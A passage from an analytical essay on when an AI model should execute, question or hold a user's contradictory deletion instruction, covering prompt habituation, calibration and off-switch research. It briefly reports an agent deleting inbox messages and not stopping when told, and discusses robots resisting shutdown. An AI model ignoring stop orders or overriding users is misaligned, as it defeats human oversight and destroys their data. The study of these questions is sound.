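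If the assistant can't reach her and must act, the constraint alone gives little guidance, because deleting the folder after a slip goes against her will, and so does keeping it after a revision. If the assistant considered only the chance of going against her will, it would delete the folder whenever p was below 0.5, whereas under the threshold rule it keeps the folder at p = 0.05.

The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a contractualist approach that could resolve this disagreement. It permits interventions people would agree to if they had suitable knowledge and motives, such as intervening briefly to find out whether a suicidal person has depression. Most users would presumably agree in advance that an assistant in doubt should keep a folder until it can ask them. Keeping the folder then follows from what they want, provided the assistant tells them as soon as it can.

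The two sides therefore disagree mainly about a user who has been informed and has answered. In that case, the argument for treating her control as a constraint is stronger than the argument for weighing it against other considerations, at least when only her own files are at stake. To overrule her, the assistant would need to know how likely she is to regret the deletion and how much she values her control, and she can judge both better than it can.

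A user may also have given an instruction about her later instructions, such as "Keep the 2024 folder, even if I tell you to delete it." Arneson's definition of a paternalistic policy, which Groll quotes, covers restrictions that go against either a person's present will or her prior commitment. So the assistant can't decide which message to follow just by respecting her will. Mill thought people should generally keep the engagements they make with one another, but nobody else relies on this one, so she can release herself from it. The assistant should quote her earlier words in full and accept her answer. If she wanted protection against an impulse, a day's delay she chose herself would serve her better than a refusal she can't override.

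### Who gets questioned most

Average losses can hide differences between users. In the example, 30 per cent of slips and 10 per cent of revisions come in messages full of typing errors, so when there is a Trash folder, the assistant queries those messages and executes the rest. Suppose a user writes in a second language, and 60 per cent of both her slips and her revisions look error-ridden to the assistant. Her typing errors then don't help it tell the two apart. In every thousand contradictions, an assistant that applies the general figures will question 570 of her 950 revisions, compared with 95 for the average user. Including the slips, it will ask her 600 questions, which will take her 300 minutes and save her 150.

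People who frequently revise their instructions have a related problem. Suppose one user makes 5 slips and 950 revisions in the time a colleague makes 5 slips and 95 revisions. If deleted items go to a Trash, the same rule about typing errors catches an average of 1.5 slips for each of them, saving each 7.5 minutes. The colleague spends 5.5 minutes answering questions and so saves time overall, but the frequent reviser spends 48 minutes. If deletion is permanent, asking every time is worthwhile for both, but it takes the colleague 50 minutes and the frequent reviser about 8 hours. A Trash would help the frequent reviser far more than any adjustment to the threshold.

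These shares are assumptions to show the mechanism, and the real ones could be milder or worse. A developer could measure them by recording how often users in different groups confirm an instruction when the assistant questions it. If nearly everyone in one group does, the assistant is questioning that group too often.

The assistant could learn each user's own rates, but treating people individually risks stigmatising them. Turner argues that general laws are less likely to stigmatise anyone because they discriminate less between people than individual treatment does. A user who learns that the assistant questions her more than her colleagues because it has classed her as error-prone has reason to take the questions personally, which she wouldn't have if she knew it asked everybody before a permanent deletion.

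If deletion is permanent, asking every time is nearly as good as using the evidence, so a uniform rule has almost no disadvantage. If deleted items go to a Trash, always executing loses only about 7 seconds more per contradiction than using the evidence. The assistant can save part of that time without treating anyone with extra suspicion, if it uses a person's history only to ask her less often than the general rule requires.

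## What if users confirm without reading?

The calculations that involve asking a question have so far assumed that the user reads it and answers correctly. But a user who has clicked through forty questions today may click "Delete 2024" on the forty-first without taking in what it says. The question then takes up her time without preventing the loss of the folder.

Let r be the fraction of slips that a question catches. If the instruction is a slip, the user corrects it with probability r, and otherwise the assistant executes it with her apparent approval. Assume that users who meant what they wrote always confirm. The expected loss from asking is then

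k + p × (1 − r) × C_S

Asking is better than executing when this is less than p × C_S, which simplifies to k < p × r × C_S, so the rule becomes:

ask rather than execute when p > k / (r × C_S)

If r is 1, this equals the earlier threshold. If questions catch only half of slips, the threshold doubles, because answering still takes the user half a minute but brings half the benefit.

Inattention also makes asking worse compared with holding, since a held instruction can't destroy the folder and a carelessly confirmed one can. Asking is better than holding only when

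p < (C_R − k) / (C_R + (1 − r) × C_S)

As r falls, the range of p in which the assistant should ask therefore shrinks from both ends.

### How many bad prompts do people catch?

In August 2026, Anthropic announced that its coding agent, Claude Code, would stop asking most users to approve individual commands and would use an automated check to review them instead. The announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), includes an experiment on how well people had been reviewing commands.

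Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor, telling them only that it was a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) blocked the command. The share was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The automated check, which also makes errors, blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

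The result suited Anthropic, which was presenting a product that replaces these prompts. The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, which probably made them less careful than they would be at home. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the fall from 17 to 5 per cent compares different people. Testers who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker and more careless from the start. Willison (2026), in a blog post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that confirmation fatigue is real but adds no measurements.

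Anthropic also reports that users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts in real sessions. An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave 93 per cent. A high approval rate doesn't prove that people aren't reading, since most of the commands are presumably harmless. The planted command is better evidence, because users should have refused it.

Other people have done much better. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people without professional software backgrounds to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had requested. Going by Yan's figures, participants who decided on each action separately blocked about 60 per cent of those 7. The actions were everyday ones, such as spending money and deleting things, and were described in plain language.

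Neither figure measures how often people catch their own slips, because in both experiments the bad action came from the agent. A user who sees "An hour ago you asked me to keep the 2024 folder" has an advantage over a tester looking at a shell command, because she knows what she wanted. But she also believes she has already told the agent this, so she may treat the question as a formality.

### The example with r = 0.136

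Anthropic's figure can still illustrate how much inattention matters. If r is 0.136, the threshold for asking rather than executing rises about sevenfold. In the table's example of a Trash from which users recover 99 per cent of wrongly deleted folders, C_S is 35 minutes.

| | Trash, every slip recovered | Trash, 99% recovered | Permanent deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask rather than execute above, if r = 1 | 0.1 | 0.014 | 0.00017 |
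| Ask rather than execute above, if r = 0.136 | 0.74 | 0.105 | 0.0012 |
| Loss from executing at p = 0.05 | 0.25 minutes | 1.75 minutes | 150 minutes |
| Loss from asking at p = 0.05, r = 0.136 | 0.72 minutes | 2.0 minutes | 130 minutes |
| Loss from holding at p = 0.05 | 14.25 minutes | 14.25 minutes | 14.25 minutes |
| Best response at p = 0.05 | Execute | Execute | Hold |

Two of the three answers have changed for the worse. With the imperfect Trash, the assistant should ask an attentive user, but asking this user loses more time than it saves. Asking is worthwhile in that case only if she would catch at least 29 per cent of slips.

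With permanent deletion, asking is still better than executing, but only by about 20 minutes out of 150, and it is now far worse than holding. The assistant should ask only when p is between 0.0012 and 0.0056, and hold above that. At p = 0.05, the user would have to catch about 91 per cent of slips for asking to be better than keeping the folder. If the user caught 60 per cent, the rate implied by Yan's study, asking would still have an expected loss of about 60 minutes.

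The sevenfold increase depends on careless users still spending half a minute on the question, and they probably don't. If a careless click takes 2 seconds, the threshold for the fully recoverable Trash is 0.049, so asking at p = 0.05 is about as good as executing. The quicker click hardly matters for permanent deletion, where the expected loss from asking is still about 130 minutes, nearly all of it from slips that the user has confirmed. A designer who assumes that the question removes the risk will underestimate that loss by a factor of about 260.

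### How quickly attention fades

When a prompt is repeated, people pay less attention to it, until they approve it without reading. This is called *habituation*, and most of the research on it concerns security warnings, such as a browser's message that a website may be unsafe. Habituation begins almost immediately. In a brain-imaging study, *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues found that activity in the brain's visual processing centres dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning.

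Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013), in *Your Attention Please*, tested whether people notice when a familiar dialog changes. They told 872 online workers to dismiss as many copies of a dialog as they could in five minutes. For the first two and a half minutes, only "Yes" worked, and a line of text showed a count of the dialogs. Then the line changed to an instruction to press "No" to finish the task early. Among workers shown an ordinary dialog, only 14 per cent pressed "No" the first time the instruction appeared, and 61 per cent never did.

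That experiment had no group who had seen only a few dialogs, so it couldn't show how much of the inattention came from repetition. Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues included such a group in the follow-up, *Harder to Ignore?*, and found that more repetition cut the share of people who responded to the change to a third. When Busse, Fahl and colleagues repeated part of the follow-up in *Replication* (2019), 28 per cent of people noticed the change after one ordinary dialog and 15 per cent after twenty. The median time people spent on the last dialog before the change fell from 9.3 seconds to 2.

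These tasks were artificial and over in minutes. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues followed 102 students for three weeks as they installed apps on their own phones from a store the researchers secretly ran. The students had passed a quiz on four permissions they must refuse, including one that let an app delete their photos. They saw about five permission warnings per weekday. Students who always saw the same warning design refused 87 per cent of the risky apps at the start and 55 per cent by the end. Refusals partly recovered after a day without warnings, but not enough to stop the decline.

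People also pay less attention to warnings they have never seen before if those warnings resemble something familiar. In *The Fog of Warnings*, Vance, Eargle and colleagues had 600 people sort pictures of Batman and showed each person one warning, either after the first picture or after 14 routine notifications about their score. The notifications raised the share of people who clicked through a similar-looking permission warning from about 25 to 46 per cent, a 2.6-fold increase in the odds. They had no significant effect when the warning looked different. People responded no faster to a picture of a yellow duck, used as a check, after the notifications than before them, so the researchers conclude that general tiredness wasn't the cause.

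An assistant's harmless messages can therefore make users less likely to read its important ones. If the notice "I've moved the 2024 folder to the Trash" and the question "Should I delete it permanently?" appear in the same box with the same button, users who get used to dismissing the notice will be somewhat more likely to dismiss the question without reading it.

### False alarms and rare slips

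Confirming without reading can be sensible. Suppose an assistant asks before every move to the Trash. At the earlier rate of one slip per 10,000 instructions that contradict nothing, reading each question would take the user half a minute and save her an average of 0.0005 minutes. But the habit becomes a problem if she also confirms a permanent deletion without reading.

Bravo-Lillo and colleagues compare computers to the boy who cried wolf because computers ask hundreds of times about things like outdated file formats when there is no real threat. Reason's warning that false alarms erode operators' trust also applies here. By the earlier figures, an assistant with an attentive user asks roughly two needless questions for every question about a real slip when the Trash is fully recoverable, and roughly nineteen when deletion is permanent. The rule for asking therefore produces the highest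 proportion of false alarms where a careless confirmation does the most harm.

Rarity may also make slips harder to notice when they occur. In the phone experiment, where over a third of warnings were risky, people at first refused 87 per cent of risky apps. In Yan's experiment, where the share was similar, people refused about 60 per cent of unwanted actions. In Anthropic's, where each session contained one dangerous command, they blocked 13.6 per cent. But the students knew in advance exactly what to refuse, and the tasks differed in other ways too, so we can't tell from these figures how much rarity contributed. The main experiment by Busse and colleagues, with 1,236 people, can't settle this either. Careless clicks were 16 percentage points more common among people who began with twenty harmless dialogs than among those who began with one, but the first group also met bad dialogs less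 often afterwards.

Users may also skip the check because they trust the assistant. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites an experiment in which people using an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one, but were more likely to believe it was secure. A user who finds her assistant reliable may assume that it wouldn't offer to delete anything important, when in fact it is asking because it relies on her to know what is important.

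### What one question does to the next

Since each question makes the next one less effective, k understates what a question costs. Let δ be the amount by which one question lowers r for each later one. The full cost of asking is then

k + δ × (the sum of p × C_S over the later questions)

where the sum covers only questions that come before the user's attention recovers.

Spreading the fall from 17 to 5 per cent among Anthropic's testers over 50 prompts gives a rough δ of 0.0024. At p = 0.05, a permanent deletion puts 150 minutes at risk, so each earlier question adds 0.0024 × 150 = 0.36 minutes to the expected loss from that deletion. If two such deletions are still to come, a question adds 0.72 minutes to the expected loss, which is more than the half minute it takes to answer.

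When the message was full of typing errors and the folder would go to the Trash, asking an attentive user was better than executing by only 0.18 minutes. If the assistant expects to ask about even one permanent deletion later in the session, it should skip the question about the Trash so that the user is more likely to read the later one.

Turan (2026) simulates the same effect in *Oversight Has a Capacity*. A program scores 125 actions by a coding agent for risk and sends those above a cut-off to a human reviewer. The reviewer is perfectly reliable for a set number of reviews, then each further one lowers her reliability by 2 percentage points, down to a minimum of 20 per cent. If she tires after 25 reviews, 57 per cent of the dangerous actions get through when she is sent every action, and 42 per cent get through when she is sent only the riskiest 64 per cent.

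No people took part in the simulation, and Turan acknowledges that the result follows from the assumed fatigue. It shows that asking more questions can make an assistant less safe, but it doesn't show how many questions it takes for that to happen.

Users can also turn questions off, which reduces r to zero. According to Anthropic, 62 per cent of Claude Code users have bypassed permission prompts or told the program not to ask again about shell commands, and 25 per cent of interactive sessions start with the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt had been uninformative, typically because it showed a command instead of what the command would do. (Some reports fall into both groups.)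 People mostly report things that went wrong, so these counts don't show how often automatic approval causes harm.

Careless answers also mislead the developer. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found that software practitioners click through familiar prompts and sometimes skip review when they are short of time, and it warns against reading repeated approval as growing trust. Suppose a developer estimates the base rate of slips by counting how often users correct an instruction when the assistant questions it. If 50 of 1,000 questioned instructions are slips and users catch 13.6 per cent of them, the developer will see about 7 corrections and conclude that the base rate is 0.7 per cent instead of 5 per cent. For the same reason, a group of hurried users would seem to make few slips, and the developer would think the assistant questions them too often.

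### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

The evidence on habituation and recovery supports asking less often, but the total number of questions isn't all that matters. In Yan's experiment, some participants first set rules for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They then saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, yet blocked 20 percentage points fewer of the unwanted actions than people who decided on each action separately. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and they approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead. The groups differed in several ways, so the experiment doesn't show that fewer prompts made people careless, but it does show that cutting prompts by 40 per cent doesn't necessarily make people read the rest.

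The questions to cut are those below the threshold and those about actions the user can undo. With the 99 per cent Trash, a notice with an undo button has an expected loss of about 1.6 minutes even if it alerts only 13.6 per cent of users who slipped, compared with 2.0 minutes for a question that catches the same share.

A review of the whole plan could replace many separate questions. Anthropic's users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3 per cent of permission requests. That suggests they read plans more carefully, but people can also reject a plan because they prefer another approach. Anthropic doesn't report planting errors in plans, so we can't calculate r from this figure. For the clear-out, the assistant could show one list of proposed deletions before it starts, with the 2024 folder at the top and the earlier instruction beside it. The user might well miss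 the folder if it were in the middle of thirty others.

There is better evidence for changing the question itself. The table's last column gives the expected loss from asking about a permanent deletion if r equalled the share of people who noticed with the change in place. It excludes any extra time.

| Change to the dialog | Noticed or refused without it | With it | Loss from asking at p = 0.05 |
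|---|---|---|---|
| High-contrast colours (Bravo-Lillo and colleagues) | 14% | 15% | 128 minutes |
| A wait while a highlight moves to the text (Bravo-Lillo and colleagues) | 14% | 59% | 62 minutes |
| Moving the mouse across the text (Bravo-Lillo and colleagues) | 14% | 58% | 64 minutes |
| Retyping the text (Bravo-Lillo and colleagues) | 14% | 74% | 40 minutes |
| Moving the mouse across the text, after twenty dialogs (Busse and colleagues) | 15% | 37% | 95 minutes |
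| A changing appearance, after three weeks (Vance and colleagues) | 55% | 76% | 37 minutes |

Making people interact with the text helped a lot, while making it more conspicuous had almost no effect. It is less clear whether the protection lasts. *Harder to Ignore?* reports that two designs requiring interaction stayed effective with repetition. In the replication, moving the mouse across the text still helped, but the share of people who noticed fell from 55 per cent after one dialog to 37 per cent after twenty. In the main experiment by Busse and colleagues, the same design eliminated nearly all of the extra carelessness in the group shown twenty harmless dialogs.

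These designs also slow down users who meant what they wrote. Moving the mouse across the text added 3 to 4 seconds even after practice, and retyping takes longer. A delay of a few seconds is worth it before a permanent deletion, but the delays would add up if users faced one before every move to the Trash.

The most realistic experiment supports varying how warnings look. Vance and colleagues gave some students warnings that changed colour, symbol or animation, and after three weeks those students refused 76 per cent of risky apps, compared with 55 per cent among students whose warnings stayed the same. The first group's refusal rate had still fallen from 87 per cent, so variation slowed habituation but didn't stop it. An assistant could at least reserve a distinctive design for permanent deletions, since *The Fog of Warnings* found that habits carried over only between similar-looking messages.

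People are also more attentive when they have something to lose. In Busse and colleagues' main experiment, some participants earned a bonus of up to 50 cents and lost all of it if they accepted a message from an unknown source. This penalty reduced careless clicks by 12 to 14 percentage points. An assistant can't penalize users for careless confirmations, but it can tell them what they could lose. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that permission prompts should show whether the user could recover from the action.

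All these experiments tested whether people notice something wrong in a message somebody else wrote. A user who typed 2024 instead of 2023 might retype "2024" to confirm and still believe it was the folder she meant. Buttons that name the two actions at least make her choose an outcome, but none of these studies tested whether this helps people catch their own slips.

Some users of coding agents seem to watch the work instead of approving each step. *From Delegation to Action Approval* cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users both approved actions automatically and interrupted the agent more often than other users did. Interrupting works for a long task that is going wrong, but a permanent deletion may finish before the user can react. Yan mentions a safety researcher whose agent began deleting messages from her real inbox, despite an instruction to confirm first, and didn't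 stop when she told it to.

If deletion must be permanent and the user probably isn't reading, the assistant can greatly reduce the harm by keeping the folder and telling her so: "I've kept the 2024 folder because you asked me to earlier. You can delete it permanently here." Even if nobody reads this message, the expected loss is about 14 minutes, compared with 150 if nobody reads the question. But since 95 per cent of these users want the folder gone, many will learn to click the link as automatically as they once clicked "Delete 2024". The message should be rare, and the link should open the folder's contents before it offers to delete them.

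## How far can an assistant trust its own judgement that the user slipped?

The rules for executing, asking and holding all compare p with a threshold, but the assistant has to estimate p. Its estimates are *calibrated* if they match how often slips occur in the long run so that, for example, 5 per cent of the instructions it rates 5 per cent likely to be slips turn out to be slips.

Calibrated estimates can still be useless for telling cases apart. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that states the same confidence for every answer, equal to its overall accuracy. Similarly, an assistant could give every contradiction a 5 per cent chance of being a slip. If deletion is permanent, it would ask every time, which is nearly as good as using the evidence. Being unable to tell cases apart does little harm here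 because the assistant can ask, but poor calibration is more dangerous because it can lead the assistant to skip the question.

### Why small probabilities are hard to check

Suppose deletion is permanent and the assistant puts p at 0.01 per cent, perhaps because the user gave a reason for deleting the folder. That is below the threshold of 0.017 per cent, so the assistant deletes the folder, expecting a loss of 0.3 minutes. If 1 per cent of such instructions are in fact slips, the expected loss is 30 minutes, sixty times the loss from asking.

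| | Trash, every slip recovered | Trash, 99% recovered | Permanent deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execute without asking when p is below | 0.1 | 0.014 | 0.00017 |
| Expected loss from executing if p is 0.01%, as estimated | 0.0005 minutes | 0.0035 minutes | 0.3 minutes |
| Expected loss from executing if p is really 1% | 0.05 minutes | 0.35 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Cases without a slip needed to support executing | 29 | about 210 | about 18,000 |

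Even if the estimate is a hundred times too low, executing is still better than asking with either Trash, but the same error leads to the wrong decision with permanent deletion.

The last row shows how many instructions a developer would have to check. She would collect instructions that the assistant rated below the threshold, and so was ready to execute, and find out what each user meant. If she checks n of them and finds no slips, she can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. For permanent deletion, she would need 18,000 of these instructions. With a d′ of 2, only about 29 in every 1,000 contradictions fall below the threshold, so she would have to collect some 620,000 contradictions to find 18,000.

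Even 18,000 cases would probably be too few. As *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) notes, an event of probability μ turns up about once in 1/μ trials. If the true rate were exactly 0.01 per cent, a sample of 18,000 would contain at least one slip about five times in six. Showing that this rate was below the threshold would take about 110,000 cases. A hundredfold error is much easier to detect, because 300 cases will usually include a slip if the rate is 1 per cent.

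### How well calibrated are language models?

*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 15 language models judge their own answers. Each model answered 200 multiple-choice questions and stated how likely each answer was to be right. The models were graded by Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. Guessing among four options with 25 per cent confidence scores 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse than that. The two best models scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question.

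A good score on this test is little evidence that a model can estimate very small probabilities accurately. Stating 0.01 per cent when the true probability is 1 per cent raises the expected Brier score by only 0.0001, a thousandth of the best models' scores. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) introduces scoring rules for rare events, in its case a model producing a particular harmful output. A model that answers in whole percentages can't state the threshold for permanent deletion.

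*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that four models' stated confidence differed from their actual accuracy by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points. A statistically adjusted measure reduced the gap to 3 to 11 points. Even a 3-point gap is about 180 times the threshold for permanent deletion, though the gap may be smaller near zero than on average.

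Agents can be overconfident about whole tasks too. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found that some agents predicted they would succeed 77 per cent of the time but succeeded only 22 per cent of the time. Asking the agents to look for bugs gave the best calibration. An assistant could look for signs of a slip before estimating how likely one is, but nobody has shown that this works for contradictory instructions.

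Training can improve a model's calibration or make it worse. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be more self-consistent, cites evidence that reinforcement learning can worsen calibration. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' internal activity contains information about their accuracy that is better calibrated than the confidence they state. Adjusting the stated confidence to match that information improved calibration by a factor of 4 to 7.

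All these tests measured how well models predict their own success, not whether they know what a user meant. Whether an assistant should ask also depends on its ability, however obvious the answer might be to someone else. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) illustrates this with a robot diagnosing its own failures. Given the penalties in its example, a robot that is right 40 per cent of the time should ask for help, and one that is right 80 per cent of the time should act, even if the failure is the same.

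### What complaints leave out

A developer could correct the assistant's estimates if she knew which past instructions were slips, but what she learns about them depends on what the assistant did.

| Response | Feedback after a slip | Feedback after a revision |
|---|---|---|
| Execute | A complaint, if the user notices the loss | Usually none |
| Hold silently | Usually none | A complaint, once she finds the folder |
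| Ask | Her answer | Her answer |

Researchers call this *selective labels*. In the lending example from *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020), a bank has to make a loan to find out whether the applicant will repay it. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that when a court detains a defendant before trial, nobody learns whether he would have returned if released.

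Complaints can therefore push the threshold in the wrong direction. Suppose an assistant that can't ask starts with the right threshold for permanent deletion. Users report 80 per cent of overridden revisions, but only 5 per cent of executed slips, because most don't look for the folder or don't connect its loss with their own message. In every 1,000 contradictions, the developer receives about 430 complaints about folders that are still there and almost none about folders that are gone. If she minimises the minutes lost in the cases users report, she sets the threshold at

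0.8 × 15 / (0.8 × 15 + 0.05 × 3,000) = 0.074

instead of 0.005. With a d′ of 2, the result per 1,000 contradictions is:

| | Right threshold | Threshold learned from complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Revisions overridden | 542 | 108 |
| Slips executed | 0.7 | 11 |
| Complaints | about 430 | about 90 |
| Loss that users report | 6,600 minutes | 2,900 minutes |
| Actual loss | 10,300 minutes | 33,800 minutes |

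The reported loss falls by more than half while the actual loss more than triples. The reporting rates are assumptions, but the threshold will shift in this direction whenever users are less likely to report a lost folder than a surviving one.

Asking gives the developer better labels, but some are still wrong because some users confirm without reading. She also gets these labels only for the cases in which the assistant asked. *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents* (2026) describes the same limit for agents that can call for help. They find out whether help would have improved their work only if they call for it.

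Statistical corrections don't reliably fill the gap. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard adjustments for unrepresentative samples often fail here, even when the data include every relevant factor. The method in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) can recover exact results only if every kind of case has some chance of being labelled and, among cases with the same recorded facts, that chance doesn't depend on the outcome. Complaints break the second condition because users report the two errors at different rates.

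The assistant could meet both conditions by asking about a random 1 per cent of the instructions it would otherwise execute, provided users answer carefully. This would soon produce the 29 cases in the table for deletions that go to a Trash, but collecting the 18,000 for permanent deletions would take about 62 million contradictions.

### The off-switch game

Research on whether a machine would let people switch it off also examines the choice between acting on an estimate and letting a person decide. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) considers a robot that can take an action worth U to a human. The human knows U, which may be positive or negative, but the robot doesn't. The robot aims to do what is best for the human.

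| Robot's choice | Payoff if the human would allow the action | Payoff if the human would switch the robot off |
|---|---|---|
| Act immediately | U | U |
| Propose the action and wait | U | 0 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

A rational human allows the action if U is positive and stops it if U is negative, so waiting always yields the larger of U and 0. As long as the robot assigns some probability to each case, waiting has the highest expected payoff, even if the robot is highly confident that the action is good.

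In the folder example with permanent deletion, deleting is worth 15 minutes more than holding if the instruction is a revision, and 3,000 minutes less if it is a slip. If the probability of a slip is p = 0.05, the expected payoff is −135.75 minutes from deleting immediately, 0 from holding and 14.25 from waiting for the user's decision. The 14.25-minute advantage of waiting over holding equals the value of asking a question calculated earlier, before subtracting the half minute the question takes. An assistant that was certain the instruction was a slip, or certain it was a revision, would see no advantage in waiting.

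User error weakens the argument for waiting. If the robot is certain of U, it should wait only for a perfectly rational human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer its passenger an off switch. For an uncertain robot whose belief about U is normal with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting is

σ² × s − |μ| × P(correction)

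Here s is the average rate at which the human's chance of allowing the action rises with U, and P(correction) is the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess. Waiting is more attractive when the robot is less certain and when the human's choices follow U more closely.

If the user gives the wrong answer with probability e, waiting is worth 14.25 × (1 − e) − 150 × e minutes at p = 0.05. This is positive only if e is below about 8.7 per cent. Otherwise the assistant should hold.

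Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more optimistic model of human error, in which mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise. If a user wrongly refused 10 per cent of deletions worth 15 minutes to her, then by their formula she would have practically no chance of approving one that loses her 3,000 minutes. Anthropic's experiment with planted commands casts doubt on this assumption, although the testers' own files were not at risk.

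The robot in the game also needs calibrated uncertainty, because people will struggle to correct it if it is overconfident and it won't be much use if it is underconfident. In simulations, the robot was most useful when it was exactly as uncertain as the evidence warranted.

### When does departing from an order help?

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) compare a robot that always follows the latest order with one that infers the human's preferences from all her orders and acts on them. They call the second robot's expected extra reward the *autonomy advantage*. If its model of the human is right, the best such robot never does worse on average than the obedient one, and it does better if she sometimes gives the wrong order. It can gain this advantage only by sometimes disobeying, and it should always obey if she never errs.

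The more often a person gives mistaken orders, the more a robot can eventually improve on them, but the longer it takes to learn from them what she wants. An assistant can therefore help an error-prone user most once it has learned what she wants, and it should trust its inferences about her least when it has just started working with her.

In simulations with ten possible actions, robots whose models left out some of the features the human cared about disobeyed too often and could do worse than the obedient robot. Robots whose models included irrelevant features as well as the right ones still did better than the obedient robot.

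In the folder example, the missing feature might be the user's promise to a client to erase the records. An assistant that considers only how useful files are will regard deleting a valuable folder as absurd and conclude that the user slipped. The more valuable the records, the more confident it will be in the wrong conclusion. To avoid this, it should consider more reasons for deleting a folder than it expects to need.

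Milli and colleagues also propose a check. The robot obeys the first ten orders and records how often its model would have chosen the ordered action had that order been its first. If the model's choices often differ from the orders, the model is probably missing something, and the robot should keep obeying. They conclude that robots should err on the side of obedience as long as their models are imperfect. However, their robot can only obey or disobey. An assistant that errs towards obedience could permanently delete the folder because of a typing error, but it can avoid that risk by asking the user to decide.

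### Later objections

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) considers a robot whose own program may be faulty. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the approach behind the off-switch game. In his example, the robot has a 10 per cent chance of containing a sign error that makes a harmful action look beneficial. In half of those cases, it ignores the human's order to shut down and causes a loss of 50, which makes the expected result negative whatever the human orders. A robot with a hard-coded rule to shut down when told to achieves an expected reward of 0.9 in the same game. The rule can still fail, because a robot may avoid the situation where the human would stop it, if it can.

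*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) shows that a small rate of user error can make asking worse than acting. In its example, an assistant is 90 per cent confident that its user wants an expensive hotel. Booking it immediately has an expected value of 40, and asking has an expected value of 40.5 if the user always answers correctly. Because asking adds only 0.5, booking without asking is better if more than about 1.2 per cent of the user's answers are misleading. In the folder example with permanent deletion, the threshold is 8.7 per cent.

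Neth also distinguishes deferring to the user's answer from learning from it. If the answer may be wrong, an assistant that must obey it can do worse by asking than by not asking. An assistant that hears the answer and then decides for itself can't expect to do worse by asking, provided the question has no drawbacks of its own, but it may overrule the user. Whether it does depends on what it believed beforehand, and Neth suspects that specifying the right starting beliefs is as hard for a designer as specifying the right goals.

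The assistant may also know something the user doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes a File Deletion Game, in which a human wants an assistant to delete some files. She knows which of two versions of the operating system she has, but only the assistant knows which version its code is written for. Running modern code on the old system crashes her computer, while running old code on the new system merely fails. If the assistant always waits for her approval, the best expected payoff is 1. The expected payoff rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs old code immediately and waits only with modern code.

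Garber and colleagues also show that the human can safely make every decision if the assistant can tell her everything it has observed. This is another reason for the assistant to quote the earlier instruction when it asks about the folder.

### When is holding without asking justified?

By the earlier rule, the assistant should hold without asking when p is above 0.967. Not asking saves at most the half minute a question takes, while a mistake wastes 15 minutes and takes the decision away from the user. If instructions that the assistant rates as 99 per cent likely to be slips turn out to be slips only 80 per cent of the time, holding wastes an average of 3 minutes, six times as long as asking takes.

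To justify holding, a developer would need evidence that the assistant's high estimates are right. About 90 confirmed slips in a row would support the threshold of 0.967. Since successful holds usually produce no feedback, the assistant would first have to ask the user whenever its estimate reached the threshold, much as the robot in the study by Milli and colleagues obeys before it acts on its own model. With a d′ of 2, only about 8 in 10,000 contradictions reach the threshold, so collecting 90 such cases would take roughly 110,000 contradictions.

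Even when the assistant is certain that the user slipped, asking can be better than holding silently. If she meant the 2023 folder, she will need 15 minutes to fix the mistake after a silent hold, but if the assistant asks, she can correct the year immediately. Asking is better even at p = 1 if more than one slip in thirty names the wrong folder.

Holding can be justified when the user can't be reached or isn't likely to read the question. In the earlier example of permanent deletion with inattentive confirmation, holding was the best response at p = 0.05, even though the user had probably meant what she wrote. The assistant didn't need to be confident that she had slipped, because keeping the folder was easy to reverse and deleting it wasn't.

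Even then, the assistant should tell her that it kept the folder. Reading the notice takes 3 seconds. If she reads it and can then delete the folder in half a minute, staying silent is better only when p is above about 0.997.

### Calculating each case or following a rule

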